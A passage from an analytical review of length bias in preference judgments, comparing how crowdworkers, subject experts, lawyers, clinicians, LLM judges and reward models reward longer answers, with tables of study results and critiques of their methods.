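| Spelling mistakes | 100 | 152 | 389 | 285 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 94 | 253 | 189 | 242 |
| Average | 93 | 154 | 316 | 259 |
| Expected score of the longer answer | 63% | 71% | 86% | 82% |

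Every group favoured the longer version of every kind of answer. This preference is not necessarily a bias, as Wu and Aji call it, because a 100-word answer has room for more useful content than a 50-word one. The prompt for the LLM judges also listed level of detail as a criterion, which could lead them to reward length.

### Why the crowdworkers' gap is smaller

Wu and Aji say that the experts were the least biased towards long answers and GPT-4 the most. The ratings support the claim about GPT-4 but not the one about experts, whose average rating gap between long and short answers is about two-thirds larger than the crowdworkers'.

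Ties may explain the contradiction. Wu and Aji base their ranking on a chart of the raters' choices by answer length, and the experts called more ties than anyone else. Suppose that in 100 pairs the crowdworkers choose the longer answer 53 times and the shorter one 37 times, with 10 ties, while the experts choose the longer answer 45 times and the shorter one 25 times, with 30 ties. The experts have chosen the longer answer less often. But because Elo counts a tie as half a win, the longer answers score 60 per cent with the experts and only 58 per cent with the crowdworkers. (These numbers are invented.)

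The experts' gap is also uncertain. If their 200 comparisons were a typical sample, only about 109 paired a long answer with a short one, so the experts' 71 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The crowdworkers' 63 per cent is just inside that margin. However, the rating method may have made the experts' gap too small. Each comparison moves a rating by at most 32 points, and each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, compared with 880 for the crowdworkers, so the experts' ratings had less opportunity to move away from 1,000.

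Careless voting would shrink the crowdworkers' gap as well. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the votes are coin flips and the longer answer scores $p$ in the rest, its overall score is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

If $p$ is 71 per cent, as it is for the experts, and 37 per cent of the votes are random, the overall score is 63 per cent. So the crowdworkers who weren't clicking at random may have liked long answers as much as the experts did.

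There are signs of such noise in the agreement between crowdworkers and experts, which was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08. GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached 0.51 with each other. But low agreement doesn't show which group was careless, and the experts agreed about as little with GPT-4, at 0.09. Crowdworkers also match experts poorly on other tasks. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median weighted kappa of 0.33 between crowdworkers and trained experts in empathic communication. However, the crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 measures, so part of the disagreement was leniency rather than noise.

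### Length against accuracy

Random votes shrink all of a group's gaps by a similar proportion, so dividing the length gap by another gap from the same raters largely cancels their effect. Averaged over long and short versions, correct answers scored higher than those with three major errors by 50 points among the crowdworkers, 234 among the experts, 504 for GPT-4 and 306 for Claude-1. The length gap was 1.9 times this accuracy gap for the crowdworkers, 0.7 times for the experts, 0.6 times for GPT-4 and 0.8 times for Claude-1.

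The crowdworkers gave 50 extra words nearly twice as much weight as the absence of three major errors. The experts gave the extra words about two-thirds as much weight as the absence of those errors. The experts' figure is rough, but the difference is large. It supports Wu and Aji's view that the experts were less biased than the crowdworkers, but not their view that GPT-4 was the most biased, since GPT-4 also responded strongly to errors.

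The most practical comparison is between a long answer with errors and a short correct one. In the next table, a positive number means the long answer got the higher rating.

| Errors in the long answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | +104 | +108 | +319 | +213 |
| About three minor | +62 | −5 | +110 | +130 |
| About three major | +55 | −137 | −235 | −73 |

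The crowdworkers favoured the long answer in every row. Even when it contained advice like the ten cups of coffee, its expected score against a short correct answer was 58 per cent among crowdworkers, compared with 31 per cent among experts. Like the experts, GPT-4 rated short correct answers well above long ones with major errors, but its written explanations show that it sometimes noticed the errors and still preferred the long answer.

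The experts tolerated one minor error, such as an invented name or a wrong number, about as readily as the crowdworkers did. They may have missed the error, or they may have decided that the fuller answer was still better despite it.

### Separate ratings for accuracy and helpfulness

Wu and Aji next had the crowdworkers, the experts and GPT-4 judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On helpfulness, the experts again favoured long answers strongly and the crowdworkers only slightly. Averaged across correct answers, answers with one minor error and both kinds of learner English, long versions scored 59 points higher than short ones among the crowdworkers, 230 among the experts and 369 for GPT-4. The definition of helpfulness included depth, which gave the long versions a legitimate advantage. Some of the experts' overall preference for length may therefore have been a preference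 for depth.

That can't explain the accuracy ratings. The correct answers had no factual errors at either length, so their accuracy ratings should have been about equal.

| Accuracy rating | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1,056 | 1,180 | 1,200 |
| Correct, short | 963 | 1,040 | 1,158 |
| One minor error, long | 1,026 | 1,090 | 1,120 |

Experts rated the long correct answer 140 points above the short correct answer, and crowdworkers rated it 93 points above. Both groups also rated the long answer with an error as more accurate than the short correct answer. GPT-4's gap between the two correct answers was only 42 points, and it ranked both above the one with an error.

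This comes close to length bias in the strict sense, because the longer answer was no better on the quality the raters were judging. Having a master's degree did not visibly protect raters from the effect. They may have taken length as a sign of correctness, as participants did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, or they may have let a good overall impression influence every rating. "Accuracy" also included logical consistency, and a longer answer can spell out its logic more fully, but that seems unlikely to account for 140 points on simple general questions.

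### The reasons specialists give

Xu and colleagues hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history through the freelancing site Upwork. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and had worked in it, for example as a teacher. Some of the answers they judged came from Reddit and the others from a version of GPT-3, a very old OpenAI model. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, compared with the minute or two that crowdworkers typically spend, and wrote a paragraph to explain each choice.

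Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for WebGPT, an OpenAI project from 2021. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were much more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail. The two groups cited ease of understanding equally often, and it was the most common deciding factor.

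The two groups judged different questions and answers from different models. The specialists' explanations were also about three times as long on average, which gave them room to mention more criteria. The extra length alone might double their mentions of accuracy and completeness, but it can't explain why the crowdworkers cited conciseness and specificity more.

These reasons suggest that specialists and crowdworkers respond to different things in a long answer. A rater who cares about completeness will tend to choose the longer one. The crowdworkers' reasons are mixed, since a wish for specific detail favours longer answers and a wish for conciseness favours shorter ones. Their praise for concise answers doesn't fit well with the idea that people without knowledge of the subject simply choose the longer text. But raters can easily cite conciseness after choosing the shorter answer for another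 reason, and stated reasons don't show how often each group chose the longer one.

The results for the history questions hint at a preference for longer answers. The human-written answers averaged 356 words, much longer than the model's, and the historians preferred them in about three-quarters of the pairs. The specialists in economics and law preferred the model's answer in nine out of ten pairs. The historians may have valued fuller answers, but their questions were also the longest and most complex, so the model's answers may have been worse.

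Xu and colleagues found that experts' agreement about which answer was better ranged from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. They argue that this disagreement isn't a failure, because two competent people can weigh accuracy, completeness and clarity differently. If so, some of the variation in experts' length preferences is a matter of taste that more knowledge wouldn't remove.

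### Training annotators to ignore length

A company that collects preference data can also tell its annotators how to treat length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Over 6,400 annotators contributed. They could search the internet but not use language models, and they explained each choice in one or two sentences. Raters of scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience in software engineering.

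The table shows how many of the reasons contained at least one word from a list about length, such as "concise", "detailed" or "longer", and how many contained at least one from a list about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing".

| Type of question | Extra qualification | Mentions length | Mentions correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 31.3% | 49.4% |
| Science and maths | Relevant degree | 33.5% | 62.4% |
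| Code | Software engineering experience | 38.0% | 55.1% |

Annotators with specialist qualifications mentioned correctness more often, but they mentioned length no less often. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure for code to their own guidelines, which told annotators to check whether programs had enough explanatory comments. The word list includes praise for both short and long answers, so the percentages measure how often annotators mentioned length, not whether they favored longer or shorter answers.

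Under the guidelines, length should usually have no direct effect on an annotator's judgment. Annotators should penalise irrelevant detail as a lack of clarity and missing information as a lack of completeness, and should slightly prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. An annotator who followed this last rule would choose the shorter version in every true expansion pair, regardless of personal taste, so data from trained annotators partly reflect the rules they were given.

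Rules like this only work if the annotator recognises the tie. Someone who mistakes padding for thoroughness will reward it under completeness and believe they have followed the guidelines. One example in the paper suggests that the rule didn't keep answers short. When asked for a folk tune in written notation, the starting model gave a tune and a brief explanation. After training with a reward model based on the English-language and code data, it gave an answer several times as long, with a guide to the notation, a list of software and five tips for composers. A single example can't show what caused the change, but a tie-break in favour of short answers should encourage the opposite.

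*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* found that length also affected the scores that even highly trained raters gave to school essays.

### Lawyers

The clearest evidence about specialists comes from legal work. The 51 lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. As described earlier, their preference for the higher-level documents disappeared when the researchers reversed the difference in length.

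The reversal mattered for both sizes of quality gap:

| Comparison | Wins for the excellent document when longer | Wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 64.2% | 45.0% |

The excellent document lost to the intermediate one slightly more often than to the good one, even though the intended difference in quality was largest between excellent and intermediate. If specialists gave length little weight, the excellent document should have kept most of its lead over the intermediate one. The longer rewrites may also have been better, so the result doesn't measure length bias alone. But it does show that specialists with a median of ten years in practice can strongly prefer longer documents.

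The answers lawyers write look quite different from the ones they choose. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), expert reference answers to legal research questions averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320. Only one model wrote less than the experts. The models' extra text was mostly section headings, background law and point-by-point discussion of undisputed matters, while the experts stated the holding and the controlling authorities directly.

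These experts wrote answers but didn't rate any, so they may not share the preferences of the lawyers who compared documents. Still, a complete legal answer can evidently be much shorter than most models make it. A lawyer who prefers the longer of two model answers may still be right, because the models that wrote more also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. GPT-5.5 was an exception, ranking second in accuracy with about 990 words.

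### Clinicians

Clinicians also tend to choose longer answers, but it is less clear that length is the reason. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, who typed their own medical questions and compared answers from two unnamed models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, about 15 per cent more than the median of 3,804 for the others.

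Wu and colleagues then fitted a model much like the style control on Chatbot Arena. Clinicians seemed to like bold text (coefficient 0.631) and dislike lists (−0.399). Length had a coefficient of 0.118, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.073 to 0.322. Because the interval includes zero, the researchers conclude that length doesn't contribute meaningfully to preferences after accounting for other features.

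The data don't support such a firm conclusion, because the same interval includes 0.2381, the latest length coefficient for the general public on Chatbot Arena. If the two sites scaled their features in the same way, 1,571 votes are too few to tell whether clinicians are indifferent to length or like it as much as the general public does.

Clinicians don't seem to read everything either. They spent a median of 55 seconds on a comparison, while two answers of typical length take more than five minutes to read at a normal pace. Some clinicians may have started reading while the text was still streaming, and a tenth of them took over five and a half minutes. But most must have skimmed, and clinicians can use their medical knowledge to catch errors only in the parts of an answer they look at.

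The clinicians explained their choice for 153 of the votes. About a third of the explanations concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. One clinician called an answer unwieldy and added, "I prefer a brief answer". Depth and detail made up three-quarters of the reasons for questions about documentation, such as templates for patient notes, while clarity and presentation made up 60 per cent for questions about communication with patients. Specialists seem to want detail for some tasks and not for others, so experts' average length preference depends heavily on what they were asked to judge.

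### Programmers

There seems to be no comparable study of whether programmers prefer longer answers. The closest is *DeepRepoQA* (2026), in which people and language models scored the same answers to questions about code repositories. The models' scores rose slightly relative to the human scores as answers got longer, with a correlation of 0.179. Length therefore explains about 3 per cent of the variation in the difference between the two sets of scores. This suggests that people gave a little less credit for length than the models did, but it doesn't show whether people gave any. The difference also didn't change steadily with length, since the models' scores were closest to the human scores on answers of medium length.

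### Does expertise reduce length preference or length bias?

Expertise doesn't seem to reduce the preference for longer answers. In the one experiment that compared the two groups directly, educated readers favoured longer answers at least as much as crowdworkers did. Lawyers and clinicians also usually chose longer answers. Experts may do this because they value completeness, but the lawyers decided quickly and the clinicians even more quickly, so they may not have read the answers carefully.

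The evidence that expertise reduces length bias is stronger for false content than for padding. Wu and Aji found that experts turned against a long answer when it contained major errors, while crowdworkers did not. Specialists should be even better at catching errors that take technical knowledge to see. But knowledge gives a rater no reason to reject a sentence that is true but unnecessary. When both versions were correct, the educated readers still judged the longer one more accurate. Nobody appears to have given crowdworkers and subject specialists the same pairs of shorter and expanded answers, so the effect of specialist knowledge on how raters judge padding is unknown.

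A developer who replaces crowdworkers with experts should therefore expect long, wrong answers to win less often in the preference data. A chatbot trained on that data may be more accurate, but there is little reason to think its answers will be shorter.

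## LLM judges compared with humans and with one another

Many developers use LLM judges because they cost much less than human raters. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) put the cost of a GPT-4 comparison at about $0.05, against $0.75 for three minutes of a person's time at $15 an hour. The saving is less attractive if judges reward length more than people do. On ordinary pairs of answers, both people and judges tend to choose the longer one, and study results differ on which does so more. When the longer answer is mostly padding, people in the one direct test leaned toward the shorter version, while some judges still chose the longer one.

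### GPT-4 and human votes in 2023

Saito and colleagues first tested whether GPT-4 preferred longer answers. They had a small open model write 100 answers to each of three prompts, which asked for a travel blog about Hawaii, an email to a professor and a blog post comparing smartphones. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to the same prompt in both orders, and the researchers counted a draw unless it chose the same answer both times. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the lengths differed greatly.

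The longer answers may simply have been better, so the researchers turned to human votes for comparison. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant. When people had chosen the longer option, GPT-4 usually agreed with them. When people had chosen the shorter one, it agreed much less often. Saito and colleagues define verbosity bias as the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

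$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the longer})$$

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, so both departed from the human votes mainly in favour of longer answers.

This definition makes the human vote the standard, whether or not people were right. Saito and colleagues argue that a judge meant to replace human raters only has to reproduce their choices. A judge that copied a human length bias perfectly would therefore score zero. The table shows the scores of five invented judges on 100 pairs in which people chose the longer answer 60 times.

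| Judge | Disagreements when people chose the longer (60 pairs) | Disagreements when people chose the shorter (40 pairs) | Score | Times the judge chose the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Tosses a coin | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Makes equal numbers of errors both ways | 12 | 12 | 0.10 | 60 |
| Leans toward length | 12 | 20 | 0.30 | 68 |
| Always chooses the longer | 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 100 |

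The third judge chooses longer answers exactly as often as people do and still gets a positive score, because 12 errors are a larger share of 40 pairs than of 60. Whether GPT-4's score could have arisen that way depends on how often people chose the longer option. If they chose it 60 per cent of the time, GPT-4 would have had to disagree with 98 per cent of the votes for shorter answers, which is implausible. At 70 per cent, it would have needed to disagree with only 57 per cent of them. GPT-4 probably did favour length more than the human voters, but the score alone doesn't prove it.

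Other results from 2023 varied with the task. Saito and colleagues describe a test in which the creators of MT-Bench lengthened lists by repeating items. GPT-4 preferred the repetitive list less than 10 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 preferred it more than 90 per cent of the time. In another study they cite, GPT-4 rated shorter summaries higher for faithfulness and coverage when it scored them one at a time. In Wu and Aji's experiment, by contrast, GPT-4's ratings of long and short answers differed much more than those of either group of people.

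### Human and LLM votes in ten Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a much larger comparison, found that people favoured longer answers slightly more than the LLM judge did. It compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, using 20 questions per language that native speakers wrote about health, finance and local culture. Three native speakers judged each of the 21,690 pairs of answers and recorded a spoken reason for their choice. They worked for Karya, an Indian data company that focuses on rural and marginalised communities, and most had never worked with chatbot answers before. GPT-4-32K, a version of GPT-4 that accepts longer inputs, judged the same pairs.

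GPT-4 and human annotators both slightly favoured longer answers. The preference grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, GPT-4 chose it about 60 per cent of the time, and people slightly more often. Watts and colleagues suspect the preference weakened because very long answers often contained gibberish, as many of the models handled Indian languages poorly.

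Skimming probably doesn't explain the human preference. Answers were limited to 300 words, and annotators took about five minutes per judgement, which is enough time to read two such answers twice at 240 words a minute. The annotators may have wanted the extra content. Watts and colleagues noticed that people liked friendly answers that explained things with examples, and adding examples makes an answer longer.

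The small difference between people and GPT-4 may also come from ties, which GPT-4 called less often. When the human annotators had found made-up information in both answers, GPT-4 picked a winner 87 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for people. If the win rates leave out ties, the human rate mostly covers pairs with a noticeable difference, while GPT-4's includes many close calls that pull it toward 50 per cent. People could then have a slightly higher rate without caring more about length.

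### Padded answers and human votes

Ordinary pairs like these can't show whether people or judges are more easily impressed by padding. The 100 length pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made by double rewriting are a better test.

Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited three raters for each pair on Prolific, from the United States and the United Kingdom. All had passed the platform's assessment for AI rating work. Raters could call a tie and had to write a reason for each choice. The researchers paid them $1 for a task of three to four minutes and warned that they would not accept careless submissions.

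The human majority chose the longer version in 33.7 per cent of the pairs. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, chose it 60.1 per cent of the time on average.

The human figure seems to rest on the 89 pairs that remained after the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, since 30 of 89 is 33.7 per cent. The margin of error is about 10 points in either direction, so people probably did have some preference for the shorter versions. They seldom agreed on particular pairs, though. The researchers report an agreement rate of 71.9 per cent, in which a unanimous pair counts as 1 and a two-to-one pair as 2/3. If $u$ is the share of unanimous pairs, then

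$$u + \tfrac{2}{3}(1 - u) = 0.719$$

which gives a $u$ of about 0.16. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25 per cent of the time. The raters therefore had a mild general preference for brevity but hardly any shared view of which padded answers were worse. Majority voting also makes a mild preference look stronger. If every rater independently chose the shorter version 61 per cent of the time, the majority would choose it 66 per cent of the time, which is about what happened.

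The reward models' rate is 10 points above an even split but 26 points above the human rate. With so few pairs, chance could nearly explain the 10-point difference but almost certainly not the 26-point one. The reward models therefore look much more biased when compared with humans than with an even split.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a prompt that asked for a verdict and then a short justification. The judges differed most from human opinion on length and vagueness. The researchers averaged the three judges' results, which can hide large differences between the judges. They also report mean correlations of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices, but these are averaged across length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, so they don't measure length bias on its own.

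A model's average preference can move closer to people's without its individual verdicts improving much. The researchers retrained the reward models on 1,000 extra pairs in which a deliberately lengthened answer was labelled as the worse one. The models then chose the longer version 15.2 points less often, but their rate of disagreement with the human majority fell by only 3.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval: a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0). The models may not have had much to learn, since the raters agreed so little with one another.

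These human results conflict less than they seem to with the votes on Chatbot Arena, where longer answers have an advantage. Chatbot Arena answers come from different models, and the longer one often has more to offer. Here the two versions had nearly the same content, and anyone who read them side by side could see that one used more words. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature made it more noticeable. Having to write a reason probably also made people read more carefully. The result supports the view that people usually prefer longer answers for their content, or for the content they expect to find in them. But it comes from 100 short questions and has not been repeated with hurried raters.

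### Five judges on padded answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports results for each judge separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, wrote an answer to each of 50 questions and then an expanded version meant to add detail without new facts. The questions covered maths, coding, creative writing, general knowledge and following instructions. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Judges could call a tie, which Soumik treats as the correct verdict. The score is

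$$b = P(\text{chooses the longer}) - P(\text{chooses the shorter})$$

and runs from −1 to 1. A judge that never called a tie and chose the longer answer 72 per cent of the time would score +0.44.

The same five judges were among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, with a very different result.

| Judge | Soumik, score on 50 padded pairs | Norman and colleagues, correlation on MT-Bench |
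|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two columns even rank the judges in nearly opposite order, though the correlations are too small for their ranking to mean anything.

Soumik's scores are also uncertain, with a margin of error of about ±0.25 to ±0.28 for 50 pairs with few ties. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured longer answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could easily be chance. A score near zero could mean either that a judge called most pairs ties or that it chose longer and shorter answers about equally often.

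Soumik's account of these scores contains one contradiction. In the list of main findings, all the models score below zero on the expanded pairs, but in the detailed results, three of them have clearly positive scores. The list is probably out of date, because Soumik explains that the later analysis corrects an earlier one that confused an answer's position with its length.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and labeled the answers by their actual length, so the longer answer in those 16 was the unpadded original.

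Formatting could have raised the scores if the expanded versions contained more headings and lists. In a separate test with the content held constant, four of the judges strongly favoured text in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of those pairs and chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. But formatting can't explain all of the length results, because Claude favoured Markdown nearly as strongly as the two Gemini models did (+0.68 compared with +0.72 and +0.76) but didn't favour the longer answers.

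In another 25 pairs, the judges compared a complete answer, averaging 485 words, with the same answer cut to about 40 per cent of its length. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88 per cent of the time. A judge that always picked the longer text would also pass this test, so the result is informative mainly for GPT-4o and Claude, which had no clear preference when the longer answer was padded.

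More capable judges weren't consistently less biased toward longer answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher for length bias than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas Hu and colleagues concluded from two Llama models that weaker models have the stronger bias.

### Why the MT-Bench correlations are so small

The two studies used different kinds of answer pairs. MT-Bench answers come from different models and often differ in quality, so a judge's preference for length matters mainly when the two are close in quality. The answers in a padded pair are about equally good, so even a weak preference can decide which one the judge picks.

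An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the difference in quality between ordinary answers has a standard deviation of 1, the judge gives a bonus of 0.175 to an answer that is longer by one standard deviation, and its verdicts contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. If two equally good answers differ in length by that amount, the judge chooses the longer one 72 per cent of the time, the same rate as a judge with Llama's score that never called a tie. On ordinary pairs, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict is only about 0.13 if length is unrelated to quality.

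So the same judge can look far less biased on a different kind of pair. But that doesn't explain the whole gap, because 0.13 is still more than 100 times the correlation that Norman and colleagues report for Llama.

If the longer answers on MT-Bench were slightly worse, that could have hidden a preference for length, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly for all 21 judges to produce these figures. That is hard to believe if the judges differ in how strongly they prefer longer answers, as Soumik's results suggest.

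The calculation could also have hidden a preference. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and correlated the verdict with the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. This definition leaves open whether "A" stays with the same answer or means whichever answer comes first.

| Order | Verdict by position | Length difference by position | Length difference if always X minus Y |
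|---|---|---|---|
| X first | First (+1) | +200 | +200 |
| Y first | Second (−1) | −200 | +200 |

If the researchers recorded both the verdict and the length difference by position, both change sign when the answers are swapped, and the correlation shows the preference for length. If they recorded the verdict by position but always subtracted Y's length from X's, the two rows for each pair cancel, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would have a correlation of exactly zero. Only pairs on which the judge chose a different answer when the order changed could produce a nonzero correlation.

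Nothing in the paper proves that this happened, but the results look as if it might have. All 21 correlations lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. Even if length had no effect on any judge's verdicts, only about eight of 21 independent judges would be expected to land that close to zero by chance. The judges aren't independent, because they judged the same pairs, but the clustering is still remarkably tight.

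The judges' agreement with people also makes the near-zero correlations surprising. On pairs where the human experts had a preference, the judges agreed with them 79 to 85 per cent of the time. If the experts favoured longer answers, as raters in most other studies of ordinary pairs did, the judges almost certainly did too. A near-zero correlation therefore means either that the experts' choices were unrelated to length or that the calculation cancels the effect.

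Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, so other researchers could settle the matter by recalculating the correlation with both length and verdict recorded by answer position. Until somebody does, these figures are weak evidence that judges have stopped favouring longer answers.

### What happens when a judge reasons first

Norman and colleagues also suppressed or limited the built-in reasoning of several newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep the judges comparable. They caution that their results don't describe those models with reasoning switched on. A judge that reasons through both answers might detect padding more often, or it might give more credit to an answer that elaborates every point.

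Soumik's results favour the second possibility, although they come from models released in 2024 and 2025 that reasoned because they were prompted to. The basic prompt asked for a verdict and a reason, while another required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o chose the shorter answer in two more pairs than the longer one. With the step-by-step prompt, it chose the longer answer in 13 more pairs than the shorter one, and its score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Claude's score rose from −0.12 to +0.06 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from +0.24 to +0.32. The scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed.

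A third prompt combined the analysis with a rubric for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Soumik ran it with the answers in both orders and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed, so a fixed preference for the first or second position can't explain its scores. The table compares it with the basic prompt and shows each judge's agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs.

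| Judge | Length score, basic prompt | Length score, combined prompt | Agreement with people, basic prompt | Agreement with people, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

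The combined prompt raised the length score of every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rubric may partly explain this, because an answer that elaborates each point can look more complete and more deeply reasoned even when it adds no facts. With only 50 pairs, chance could explain most of the individual changes, so their common direction is more convincing than the size of any one change.

For all five judges, a developer who chose the prompt that agreed better with human votes would have picked the one with the higher length score, although the differences in agreement for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too small to count for much. The people who labelled MT-Bench may have favoured longer answers themselves, so judges that did the same matched them better. Alternatively, careful analysis may have improved the judges' verdicts on ordinary pairs while separately making them more generous to padding.

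Some evidence suggests that analysis improves verdicts. Soumik also used 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. With the step-by-step prompt, Claude's agreement with the correct labels rose from 74 to 87 per cent, and GPT-4o and Llama improved by three to four points. Reasoning can evidently help a judge reject an attractive wrong answer without making it stricter about unnecessary words, since a true but redundant sentence contains no error to find.

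None of these experiments shows how a current reasoning model judges padded answers with reasoning on. Soumik's 50 pairs would be a reasonable place to start, after replacing the 16 failed expansions. Each model would need to judge each pair with reasoning on and off, under the same prompt and with the answers in both orders.

### Noticing length and rewarding it

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, a study of how models describe themselves, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 answers from 25 models to 20 everyday prompts. Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the answers for verbosity and four other qualities, but no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the same answers.

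The judges' verbosity ratings followed word count more closely than people's did. Across the 25 models, the correlation between average rating and average number of words was 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for people. "Verbosity" in this study meant elaboration nobody asked for, such as disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help. The judges may therefore have used word count as a cue for unrequested material, much as a hurried human rater uses it as a cue for quality.

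The difference between people and judges is less certain than the two figures suggest, because the human ratings contained a lot of noise. Each model's human score rested on a median of 37 ratings, and the scores had a reliability of only 0.31 on a scale where 1 means no random error. Noise of this kind weakens any correlation. The standard correction divides by the square root of the reliability:

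$$\frac{0.44}{\sqrt{0.31}} \approx 0.79$$

After correction, the human correlation is close to the judges' 0.87. Its confidence interval before correction is wide, from 0.08 to 0.73. People may notice length almost as reliably as the judges do but differ more in how they use the rating scale.

A verbosity rating measures how wordy a judge finds an answer, and the judge could mark the answer down for that. Contreras also had the judges rate responsiveness, a broad quality close to general helpfulness that covers how well an answer adapts to the user, organises its material and engages with the request. Across all 2,500 answers, those ratings correlated with length, Markdown formatting and exclamation marks at no more than 0.16 in absolute value. These judges seem to have given length little direct credit when they scored answers one at a time. A preference for length could still appear in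 direct comparisons, because the judge may have to choose between two answers that would get the same score separately but differ by 100 words.

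## Where LLM judges get their preference for length

Two of the five LLM judges that Soumik tested clearly favoured padded answers. A crowdworker's reasons for skimming can't explain this, because an LLM judge has no deadline, isn't paid per item and doesn't get tired. It also processes every word of both answers, so it isn't using length to guess at parts it hasn't read.

The preference has at least five possible causes, and several may operate at once:

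1. The judge learned it from people's choices during training.
2. The instructions ask for detail.
3. A longer answer exposes the gaps in a shorter one, while its own errors stay hidden.
4. The judge doesn't recognise repetition, or doesn't mind it.
5. The judge gives a verdict without checking the answers.

### Learning from people's choices

Developers train most chatbots on preference data before anyone uses them as judges. If raters chose longer answers slightly more often than shorter ones, the model may have learned to treat length as a mark of quality. In that case, changing the mix of lengths in the data should change the model's preference.

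In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tested this on reward models. They trained one on each of three datasets, had each model score eight answers per prompt, and correlated the scores with length. They then removed pairs from the data until the longer answer won as often as it lost at every length difference, and retrained the models.

| Dataset | Origin of the labels | Longer answer wins in the data | Correlation of length with reward | Correlation after balancing |
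|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | A model told to write one good and one bad answer | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The reward models exaggerated what was in the data. If length and reward both follow a bell curve, the longer of two answers gets the higher reward with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}$$

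where $\rho$ is the correlation. For WebGPT this gives about 76 per cent, whereas human raters had chosen the longer answer only 55.7 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the reward model scored newly written answers and not the ones the raters saw.

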